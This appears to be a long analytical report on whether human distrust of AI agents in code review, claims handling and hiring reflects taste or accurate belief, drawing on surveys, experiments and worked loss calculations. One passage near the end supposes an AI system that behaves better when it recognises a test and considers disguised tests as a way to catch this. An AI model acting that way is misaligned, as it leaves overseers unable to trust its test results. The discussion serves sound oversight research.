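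The main trouble is inframarginality, since these are averages over all merged requests. Suppose that 92 percent of merged human requests had a 1.5 percent chance of needing a fix and the other 8 percent had a 12 percent chance. Suppose also that 58 percent of merged agent requests had a 2 percent chance and the other 42 percent had a 6 percent chance. The averages are then

people: 0.92 × 1.5% + 0.08 × 12% = 2.34%

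agents: 0.58 × 2% + 0.42 × 6% = 3.68%.

These rates match the study's exactly, yet the maintainers in this example accept a risk of 12 percent from people and no more than 6 percent from agents. The same averages could also arise if maintainers applied the same threshold to both, or a more lenient one to agents.

Gaebler and Goel's robust test avoids some of these errors by also considering approval rates, but it would probably be inconclusive here. Farrag cites research that used an earlier version of the same collection of requests and found that popular projects accepted agent requests less often than human ones. The lower acceptance rate suggests that maintainers hold agents to a stricter standard, but the higher repair rate suggests a looser one. Both would occur if maintainers applied the same standard to everyone and agents' work was worse.

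The size of a request may matter as well. In the infrastructure study, the typical agent request changed about 250 to 300 lines, while the typical human request changed 71. Bigger changes have more room for faults and touch more files that a later fix might also touch. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human requests within projects but did not match them by size. They cite a study that found agent requests were smaller than human ones, so size could have biased their comparison in either direction.

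An auditor with good data on size would still have to decide how to use it. A maintainer accepts or refuses a whole request, so a large request with more faults is riskier to merge, regardless of its rate of faults per line. But a large request may also be worth more to the project, and a maintainer may reasonably accept more risk for a new feature than for a tidier comment. If agents and people submit different mixtures of new features and minor edits, the objection by Canay and colleagues applies here too.

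### Did anyone review the code?

An outcome test also assumes that somebody weighed the risk. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent requests. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23 percent, and the remaining 16 percent had visible human participation. Some merges happen too fast for a careful reading. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that the median time to merge requests to make code run faster was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for people.

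If maintainers merge agents' code without reading it, a high repair rate doesn't measure how much risk they would knowingly accept. They may skip the review because they trust the agent or lack time. The person who gave the agent its task may also have checked the result before the pull request was opened.

Light review doesn't obviously explain the difference between agents and people, though. In projects that had both agent and human requests, Duma and colleagues found that people had visibly taken part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agent requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones. The form of the review differed. About a quarter of the human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those on human requests. Maintainers can approve code without leaving a comment, so the true rates of human review are unknown.

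When people review agents' code, they may put more work into it than into human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The reviewers may have been stricter, or the code may have needed more correction. Either way, the corrections improve the agent's work before the project merges it, so the repair rate understates the faults in what agents originally submitted.

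### Repairs are an incomplete measure of faults

The people looking for faults in agent-written code may also differ from those looking for faults in human-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original change also opened 70 percent of the requests that repaired it. A developer with an agent can ask it to fix a trivial fault that someone working alone might leave in place. This would raise the recorded repair rate for agents even if their code were no worse.

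Many faults are not repaired within a month. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents and found that 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One fix to a permission system could deny users access they should have had. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to run, so these shares may not apply to agents' merged work in general. They also ran no human fixes for comparison.

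We also can't fix the outcome test by combining figures from different studies. The 8.4-point shortfall comes from infrastructure requests up to May 2026, the repair rates from popular projects of many kinds in early 2025, and the approval rates from five projects that mostly dealt with Devin.

The repair rates suggest that agents' merged work in those projects needed somewhat more repair than people's, so a maintainer who believed this at the time was probably right. Some of the extra strictness towards agents may therefore have been accurate statistical distrust. The rates don't show how much extra strictness that belief would have justified.

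### Maintainers who don't know the author

Hiding who wrote a piece of code removes the influence of an "AI" or "human" label on reviewers. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by AI models and 47 by people, without being told who had written each one. All the AI patches in the main analysis had passed automated tests, and the projects had already merged all the human ones months or years earlier.

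The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches. After adjusting for this rate, the study estimated that they would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They complained that the code was untidy and ignored the project's conventions, that it broke other parts of the program, and sometimes that it failed to solve the original problem. A project could therefore merge agents' patches less often than people's even if its reviewers never knew who wrote them.

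METR warns against using the study as a direct comparison between AI and people, because the models had a single attempt and no feedback. The human patches had an advantage because they had already passed the projects' own reviews. The maintainers may also have recognised old patches or guessed the author from the code's style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

Maintainers approved only 68 percent of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, although they gave most of the rejected ones high marks for progress. If two reviewers of the same project disagree this often about good human work, one refusal of an agent's patch is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion of agents.

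The study had no group of maintainers who knew where the code came from. Adding one would show how much of the gap comes from the label. The closest evidence is the Microsoft experiment described earlier, in which telling engineers that AI had helped write the code made no detectable difference to their ratings.

### How scrutiny changes with experience

If distrust of agents rests on beliefs about the quality of their work, it should weaken as an agent builds a good record. Among the 1,262 performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, projects merged between 31 and 37 percent when the agent had little or no record of success with them, and 70 percent when it had a long one. Maintainers may have learned to trust the agents, or some projects may always have welcomed agents and so given them long records of success. Qi and colleagues warn that they measured shared history, not trust.

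Companies that sell agents can observe a different kind of oversight, by the people who direct an agent while it works. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for the user's permission for each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so approving nearly all of them may have been correct.

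Approval also became less careful with repetition. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have come to trust the agent or grown tired of clicking. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

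Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier report from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. An auditor could therefore conclude that trust had risen or fallen, depending on whether they counted only approvals or only interruptions. Experienced users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems instead.

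Anthropic notes that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. The data include nobody supervising a person doing the same work, so they can't show whether users are stricter with an agent than they would be with a colleague.

### What a proper test would need

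A large company with its own software projects could collect much better data by including only requests that need someone else's approval, recording who supervised the agent and how closely, and assigning requests to reviewers at random. If the reviewers' judgement varies as much as that of METR's maintainers, they may not divide neatly into strict and lenient. The company could therefore also follow Hull's suggestion and ask the same reviewers to accept slightly more requests from both sources in randomly chosen weeks.

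The company would hide the author's identity on a random subset of the requests. A difference between reviews of labeled and unlabeled requests would show the effect of the label, as long as reviewers couldn't guess the author from the code.

Independent engineers could measure quality by checking a sample of merged pull requests for faults, instead of waiting for later repairs to reveal them. They could also check rejected requests, since the code still exists and will often run. Qi and colleagues tested 23 rejected performance fixes whose authors had claimed a measured improvement, and could reproduce the improvement in 6. A company that checked both merged and rejected requests, from humans and agents alike, would largely avoid the problem of selective labels, where quality is known only for the code that was merged.

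The reviewers would also have to estimate how likely each request is to contain a fault, and be paid for accurate estimates. An auditor could then tell dislike of agents from mistaken beliefs about their work.

This analysis requires many requests. In the example above, the true fault rates among borderline requests were 6 percent for agents and 12 percent for people. With those rates, an auditor who could pick out the borderline requests would need about 360 from each source to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An auditor who had to infer the rates by comparing strict and lenient periods would need many times more, because borderline requests are a small part of everything that reviewers approve.

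## What reviewers and the public say they object to

Maintainers merge fewer pull requests from disclosed agents than from people, but the records seldom show why. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review code. Of these, 78 percent had reviewed at least ten pull requests they considered mainly AI-written. Each person answered matched questions about pull requests from people and from AI.

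About 65 percent said they start with less trust in the AI's code, 24 percent said they trust both equally, and 11 percent said they trust the AI's code more.

| Share of respondents | Requests from people | Requests from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
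| Would block a change if part of it stayed uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop a review over missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Would stop over logic they can't confidently follow | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Would stop if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The technical reasons for stopping a review hardly differ between AI and human requests, but twice as many respondents would stop reviewing an AI's request because nobody is clearly responsible for it. When respondents judge a person's request, 78 percent consider the author's track record. For an AI's request, 58 percent consider the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and only 32 percent consider the reputation of the AI tool. Respondents were no keener to see a named maintainer on AI requests than on human ones, but about twice as many wanted a statement from someone who could explain and maintain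 the change (34 percent against 16), so a name alone doesn't seem to be enough.

When asked what makes AI requests harder to approve, 158 of 225 respondents described difficulties. About 41 percent of the 158 said that AI misses the project's context. Around 30 percent mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and the same share mentioned the lack of an accountable author. The researchers sorted the answers into eight categories, none of which was a plain dislike of machines. However, people asked about difficulties tend to give practical answers, and they may not recognise or admit a dislike.

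Respondents who had reviewed many AI requests distrusted them nearly as much as those who had reviewed few. In every group, the typical respondent rated AI one step lower on the trust scale. This makes a mistaken belief a less likely cause of the distrust, unless reviewers learn slowly or seldom find out how the code turned out.

### Who does the work?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that about 78 percent of the same 239 people said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One respondent called it unfair when AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

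An extra hour of checking is a real burden, so a reviewer who refuses a request for that reason isn't showing taste-based distrust. Resentment at the author's lack of effort is harder to classify. Of 128 people who gave usable answers about effort, 57 percent said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly worked on the change. About 61 percent found AI use acceptable if the person submitting the code understood it and took responsibility for it. These reviewers might be just as annoyed by someone who submitted a colleague's code without reading it, in which case they aren't objecting to AI itself.

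The researchers also asked whether respondents would accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52 percent would probably accept a person's change and 20 percent an AI's. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86 and 74 percent. Automated checks can miss a refactoring's side effects, so reviewers have to rely more on their opinion of the author. Antoniou's model predicts a larger gap for refactoring if distrust comes from belief, although a taste that varies with the task could also produce one. The gap was only 3 points for security-sensitive code, but few respondents would accept such changes from either a person or an AI without an explanation.

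### Limits of the practitioner survey

The researchers always asked about human requests first, and respondents knew that the survey compared people with AI, both of which could have affected the gap. The AI version of the question about accepting changes also put more emphasis on human explanation, so the researchers treat those gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Respondents may have pictured riskier or poorer code when they thought of AI. They also described their own behavior, and nobody checked their answers against their actual reviews.

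Experiments with labels suggest a smaller effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as human or AI work. As in the Microsoft experiment, the label had no statistically supported effect. Survey respondents may distrust AI requests because of what usually comes with them, such as large changes and no accountable author. An experiment that changes only the label removes those differences, so these results don't necessarily contradict the survey.

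### The public's view at equal performance

Ordinary opinion polls can't separate a fear of errors from an objection to machines. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reported in August 2026 that 64 percent of Britons rejected using AI to filter job applications. Some may expect AI to miss good candidates, while others would object even if it made no mistakes.

Psychologists have tried to remove the fear of errors by telling participants how a decision turned out. Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. People disliked machines making moral decisions even when the outcomes were good. This aversion was linked to the perception that machines can't fully think or feel. But participants may still believe a machine is less accurate than a person, because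 one good outcome could be luck.

*Artificial fairness?*, a 2021 experiment on police decisions, separately varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision and whether the decision succeeded. Participants trusted the human more on average, but nearly all of the difference came from decisions about an area. For those decisions, the gap was about 0.6 on a scale where answers typically varied by about 0.8, and it was the same after successes and failures. For decisions about an individual, participants trusted the human and the algorithm about equally.

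More recent studies tell respondents the error rates and use conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 people choose between decision-makers for bail or bank loans. Each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm with its own record of results. Among the performance measures, respondents gave the most weight to efficiency, meaning the rate of crimes or loan defaults that followed from the decisions.

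Those respondents were judging decisions about other people. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face themselves. Each person made eight choices. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants, and they differed in who decided and in what applicants could do about the decision.

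| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chooses it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

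Job seekers valued appeals about the same at error rates of 10 and 30 percent, with a difference of less than 3 points. If they valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. For example, if appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, though they acknowledge other explanations. For instance, applicants might doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes.

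The preference for a human decision was also about the same at error rates of 10 and 20 percent, and somewhat weaker at 30 percent. But this preference may not be purely a matter of taste. A job seeker with an unusual career might accept the stated average error rate and still believe that AI would misread their application. The choices were also hypothetical.

Stated distrust can depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered study of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants said how likely they were to face discrimination by AI systems and by human recruiters in public-sector hiring, with the two asked about in random order. People who thought about AI first became more concerned about human recruiters, and people who thought about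 human recruiters first became less concerned about AI. If code reviewers react the same way, the practitioner survey may have understated their distrust of AI by always asking about people first. An auditor who asks supervisors about an agent and a colleague should randomise the order.

### Is a wish for accountability a taste?

Many of these people want decisions made by someone who can explain them, take responsibility for them or hear an appeal. One reason to call this a taste is that it persists even when the human and the AI are equally accurate. Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections, which resembles Becker's employer paying extra to satisfy a preference. But Wang and colleagues caution that such comparisons aren't exchange rates.

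Distrust of an agent counts as taste-based only if the stakes are equal as well as the quality of the work, and accountability changes the stakes. Suppose 3 in 100 files are faulty, whether they come from a colleague or an agent. The colleague can explain her figures and correct a mistake quickly, so each faulty file costs the company 500 dollars. Nobody can explain the agent's figures, so each of its faulty files costs 1,500. The expected loss per file is then 15 dollars for the colleague and 45 for the agent. A supervisor who is stricter with the agent for this reason is responding to a real difference of 30 dollars a file, which would disappear if the agent's operator took on the colleague's duties to explain figures and correct mistakes.

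People want explanations from AI decision-makers as well as human ones. In a survey in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment methods, participants chose between equally accurate AI systems. They often preferred one that reasoned as a thoughtful person would, and the systems they ranked highest were easy to understand.

A supervisor's demand for responsibility, explanation or appeal shouldn't count as taste-based distrust while the agent really lacks them. If she is still stricter with the agent than with a human colleague once both have the same arrangements, that is evidence of taste. If she wrongly thinks that nobody answers for the agent, she has a mistaken belief about the stakes, which the company could correct by showing her the operator's contract.

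Objections based on dignity are different because they are to the machine itself. If someone finds it degrading for a machine to judge their hardship, no contract with its operator would change that. The definition used here counts this objection as a taste, although it may also be a carefully considered moral view. A supervisor who doesn't share it might still reject the agent's decisions because claimants would complain, and for her, those complaints are part of the stakes.

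### Changing who answers for mistakes

A company could find out how much of its supervisors' distrust concerns accountability by changing the arrangement and keeping the quality of the work fixed. It would take finished files with equal, independently verified fault rates and tell the supervisors those rates. For a random half of each source's files, a named person would explain the decision, handle appeals and repay any losses. For the other half, nobody would. That person would be the colleague for the human files and the agent's operator for the others. The approval rates might look like this:

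| Source | Someone answers for mistakes | Nobody answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 85% | 70% |
| Agent | 80% | 65% |

In an ordinary office, where the colleague answers for mistakes and nobody answers for the agent's, the gap would be 20 points (85 against 65). With equal accountability it is 5 points, so the difference in accountability explains the other 15. The remaining 5 might come from taste, or from supervisors doubting that the operator would keep its promises.

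The supervisors' own liability would have to stay the same throughout, or the gap might close only because they no longer feared blame. The company should also pay them to estimate the risk in each file, since they may assume that an operator who pays for mistakes takes more care. Explanations are worth testing separately, because an explanation also gives the supervisor evidence about whether the decision is right.

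The job seekers' choices are a partial test of this. Offering a human appeal didn't weaken their preference for a human to make the first decision, as it should have if they wanted a human mainly to have someone to appeal to. The preference was about 2.5 points stronger when an appeal was available, although that increase was not significant under a different statistical model. Wang and colleagues didn't vary who was responsible for mistakes, so making an operator answerable might still narrow the gap.

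## When distrust improves oversight and when it harms it

Whether strictness towards an agent improves oversight depends on how much loss each kind of error causes and how well the overseer can tell harmful decisions from sound ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them harmful. A reviewer flags 40 of the harmful decisions (80 percent) and mistakenly flags 95 of the sound ones (10 percent). Blocking a sound decision causes a loss of 1 unit, and letting a harmful one through causes a loss of *H*. The total loss is then 50*H* from approving everything, 95 + 10*H* from blocking only the flagged decisions, and 950 from blocking everything.

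| Cost of a harmful decision (*H*) | Approve everything | Block only flagged decisions | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 950 |
| 10 | 500 | 195 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,095 | 950 |

Blocking every decision gives the lowest total loss once the loss from a harmful decision, *H*, exceeds 85.5, the point where 95 + 10*H* reaches 950. The reviewer left 10 harmful and 855 sound decisions unflagged, and above that threshold, allowing them all causes a greater loss than blocking them all.

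A supervisor who blocks all of the agent's work may therefore look prejudiced when she is only responding to the stakes. Her strictness is taste-based only if she would be more lenient with a human colleague who she knew had the same record and the same stakes. Suppose instead that the colleague made only 10 harmful decisions in 1,000, and that allowing a harmful decision is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking only the colleague's flagged decisions would then produce a loss of 299, compared with 990 for blocking all of them. The supervisor should block everything from the agent but only the flagged decisions from the colleague, and this unequal treatment would be accurate statistical distrust.

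At a harm cost of 10, the same blanket strictness towards the agent costs the company 950 units instead of 195. To justify it, she would have to believe that more than 310 of the agent's 1,000 decisions were harmful, when only 50 are. The company loses the extra 755 units whether she believes that or just dislikes the agent.

### How blanket distrust does harm

Those 755 units are the net loss from ignoring the evidence about each case. Blocking everything stops the last 10 harmful decisions, which saves 100 units, but it also stops 855 sound decisions in which the reviewer had found nothing wrong.

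Blanket distrust can also prevent an overseer from discovering that she is wrong. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine in repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor has her own opinion of each patient and wants to know whether the machine's judgement is better or worse than hers. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy, so she updates her belief about the machine only from those cases.

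An example with invented figures shows how this can mislead her. Suppose a better machine would recommend a biopsy for 90 percent of the patients who need one and 10 percent of those who don't, while a worse machine would do so for 80 and 20 percent. Each justified biopsy then multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each needless one halves them. Suppose the machine really is better, and 30 of 100 patients need a biopsy. A doctor who follows its advice will see 27 justified biopsies and 7 needless ones, so the odds change by a factor of

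1.125²⁷ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.19.

She now thinks much less of a good machine. It also correctly advised against 63 biopsies, which would have counted strongly in its favour if anyone had checked those patients.

As her trust falls, the doctor starts to rely on her own judgement and does some biopsies that the machine advised against. This lets her check that kind of advice too, and her trust recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that this cycle never ends if too few patients need a biopsy, which with these figures means fewer than about 40 percent. They also proved that if enough patients need one, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is when it is worse.

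The same pattern appears if the doctor is moderately biased towards her own judgement, so constant overriding doesn't show whether she is biased. As de Véricourt argued in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an inherent mistrust of machines may not be the only reason people keep overruling them.

The doctor in the model still learns from the biopsies she does, but a claims supervisor who rejects every payment the agent proposes sees no results.

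### How too little distrust does harm

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. The experiment recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen job applicant had solved, or how much money a chosen borrower had paid back.

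About two thirds of the professionals got advice from an AI system, a prediction model much simpler than a current agent. One version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The other version ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which version they had and warned those with the first version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

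The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory versions of the AI equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair version, while the discriminatory version led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The professionals distrusted both versions of the AI about equally, although they had a specific reason to distrust only one.

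The discriminatory version was also more accurate, at about 92 percent against 85 percent for the fair one in the researchers' checks. Someone who cared only about pay had a reason to follow it more often, so the fact that participants followed both versions equally often may reflect some reluctance to discriminate. If so, that reluctance was too weak to prevent the bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

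*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people stuck much more closely to biased advice. In its experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the candidates for quality and used names and club memberships to signal their race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. In some conditions the bias influenced even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

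The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to settle any single choice. The harm was in the pattern across many choices, which an overseer who reviews one file at a time could easily miss.

General scepticism about AI seems to help people find errors that they can check directly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants had described their attitudes to AI and automation in a survey about a week earlier. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted too many wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants let more errors through when they had to correct the figures they marked as wrong.

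Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may just have been more careful people. They could also settle any doubt by looking at the table. A claims supervisor may have no such table, and she might reject a file she doubts instead of checking it.

In the example of the 1,000 decisions, suppose doubt makes the reviewer look harder, and she flags 90 percent of the harmful decisions instead of 80, with no more false alarms. At a harm cost of 10, the total falls from 195 to 145. This improvement doesn't depend on why she doubts the agent. Even a plain dislike of machines could improve oversight, provided it leads her to check more carefully and she still decides by what she finds.

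Checking may also help people keep their ability to judge for themselves. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that a genuine check teaches a person the same amount whatever prompted it. People have little reason to check an assistant that is always right, so they may learn less from it than from one they know makes mistakes. This prediction is theoretical, and the size of any effect among working overseers is unknown.

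### Trusting by the wrong amount or in the wrong cases

Two overseers can follow an agent equally often and get very different results, because one is better at choosing when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the share of cases in which a person goes with the AI, counting only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's. It divides the person's losses into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad, not prejudice.

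Suppose the claims supervisor and the agent disagree on 100 files, and exactly one of them is right about each. In 50 files the records are complete, and the agent is right about 45. In the other 50 some records are missing, and the agent is right about only 15. If the supervisor always followed the agent, she would get 60 files right. Her best policy is to follow it on the complete files and trust herself on the rest, which gives

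45 + 35 = 80.

Instead, she follows the agent on 40 files regardless of the records, 20 of each kind, and gets 48 right. If she had followed it on 40 complete files, she would have got 72 right. The best policy gets 80 right, 32 more than she does. Of those 32 files, 8 are reliance loss (80 − 72) and 24 are discrimination loss (72 − 48).

Learning to pay attention to the records would gain her 24 files, even if she trusted the agent no more than before. A manager who saw these results might instead tell her to trust the agent more, but if she did that on 10 more files, still without looking at the records, she would get only 50 right instead of 48. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gain available from combining both sources well, here 80 − 60, to compare results across experiments.

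When Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments, they found a similar pattern in one, by Bansal and colleagues. People in that experiment answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers hadn't improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed this overreliance but found that it lowered people's performance only a little. Most of the loss came from people choosing poorly which of the AI's answers to accept.

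The best possible score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because an analyst who already knows the answers can find patterns that nobody could have used at the time. Counting those patterns would exaggerate people's losses. Guo and colleagues checked for this by grouping similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

Research on older tools suggests that people often struggle to choose the right cases to override. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites several studies in which people typically misjudged when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues found an exception in child-welfare screeners, who were more likely to resist a score when it was wrong.

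We can't infer an overseer's motive from either reliance loss or discrimination loss. Disliking machines and underrating the agent can both lead to reliance loss. Discrimination loss often occurs simply because the overseer can't see, or doesn't notice, what separates good advice from bad.

### Risks that a good record doesn't rule out

The calculations so far assume the agent's past results are a good guide to its future ones. There are four reasons an overseer might distrust an agent more than its record seems to justify.

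Some failures are too rare to appear in the record. If an agent has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose a disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a sound decision. Approval then makes sense only if disasters happen less than about once in 10,000 decisions, and showing that would take about 30,000 decisions without one. A clerk's clean record of the same length would be no stronger evidence by itself, but the company has long experience of the worst mistakes clerks make and may have no such experience with agents.

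Errors can also repeat across copies of an agent. If each of 100 clerks has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule, about one of them will probably misread it. If 100 copies of one agent share a single 1 percent chance, the average number of errors is the same, but usually none of them will misread the rule, and one time in a hundred all of them will. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions than when they worked alone, so human review may not keep errors from clustering in this way.

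A new version of the model may behave differently from the version that produced the track record. Until the company has tested the new version, the supervisor has a reason to check more of its work, as she would with a new employee.

An AI system might recognise when someone is testing it and behave better than it does in ordinary work. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it makes other decisions. This would be a serious problem for oversight, because companies often rely on tests to decide how much freedom to give an agent.

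All four arguments are claims about risk, so an overseer can estimate how likely they are and revise them as evidence comes in. A taste requires no such estimate, and evidence about the agent's quality gives no reason to drop it. A supervisor who worries about the new version can name the failure she fears, say how likely she thinks it is, and agree in advance what results would lead her to loosen her oversight. If she gets those results and finds another reason to stay just as strict, the worry was probably not her real motive.

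The fear that an agent behaves differently in tests is the hardest to revise, because the agent would be expected to behave well in an obvious test whether or not the fear was justified. Tests that look exactly like ordinary work can provide better evidence. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose also that such an agent would fail each disguised test 20 percent of the time, while a sound agent would always pass. If the agent passes 20 independent disguised tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,600. The calculation assumes that the agent cannot distinguish the tests from ordinary work, which may be difficult to ensure with a capable system.

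### Matching the remedy to the source

A remedy for one kind of distrust can be useless or harmful for another. The European Commission drew a related distinction when it described the Joint Research Centre's project, suggesting hard interventions where people misuse AI on purpose and softer ones where they mean well.

A supervisor with a mistaken belief about the agent needs to see the current version's track record on the task she oversees. The record should include a random sample of rejected decisions that someone has investigated. Otherwise, like the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, she may not find out when she was wrong to reject one. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their own decisions or the AI's had been correct.

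Even a good record may take time to change supervisors' minds. *Believing or doubting*, by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes an anchoring effect, in which people who have formed an opinion of an AI system find it very hard to change that opinion, even when the evidence contradicts it. Showing supervisors the record before they start working with the agent might therefore help.

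Someone whose distrust is taste-based may already accept the agent's record, so the company has to limit how much the taste affects decisions. One way is to hide whether a person or an agent prepared each file, which works best when the two are about equally good. When one is worse, hiding the source also hides useful information. For example, suppose the agent makes 50 harmful decisions in 1,000, the colleague makes 10, and each harmful decision allowed through counts as a loss of 100. A supervisor who knows the source can block everything from the agent and only the flagged decisions from the colleague, for a total loss of 1,249. If she can't tell them apart, her best policy is to block only the flagged decisions from both, which raises the loss to 1,394.

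The company could also set the approval threshold itself. The supervisor would estimate each file's risk, and the company would approve every file below a fixed limit, whoever prepared it. In the first example, with a harm cost of 10, the limit would be 1/11, or about 9 percent. This approach has some support from another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They performed better when they gave a probability than when they gave a yes-or-no answer. A supervisor could still let her dislike influence her estimates, so the company would have to compare them with the results.

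Some people object on moral grounds to a machine making certain decisions at all. A fixed threshold would override that objection without answering it. The company should settle the question openly when it chooses which decisions to give the agent, so that a claimant's outcome doesn't depend on which supervisor gets the file.

When an overseer's distrust is accurate, persuading her to trust the agent more would make oversight worse. She needs better information about each case. Suppose new records let the reviewer in the first example flag 95 percent of the harmful decisions and only 5 percent of the sound ones. If allowing a harmful decision is 10 times as bad as blocking a sound one, the total loss would fall from 195 to 72.5. Blocking everything would become the better choice only when that ratio exceeded 361, up from 85.5, so the company could use the agent for riskier work. Guo and colleagues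 likewise suggest designing explanations to help people see where an AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of trying to adjust their overall trust. Where the distrust comes from a lack of accountability, the remedy is to make someone answerable for the agent's mistakes.

### What European law covers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output.

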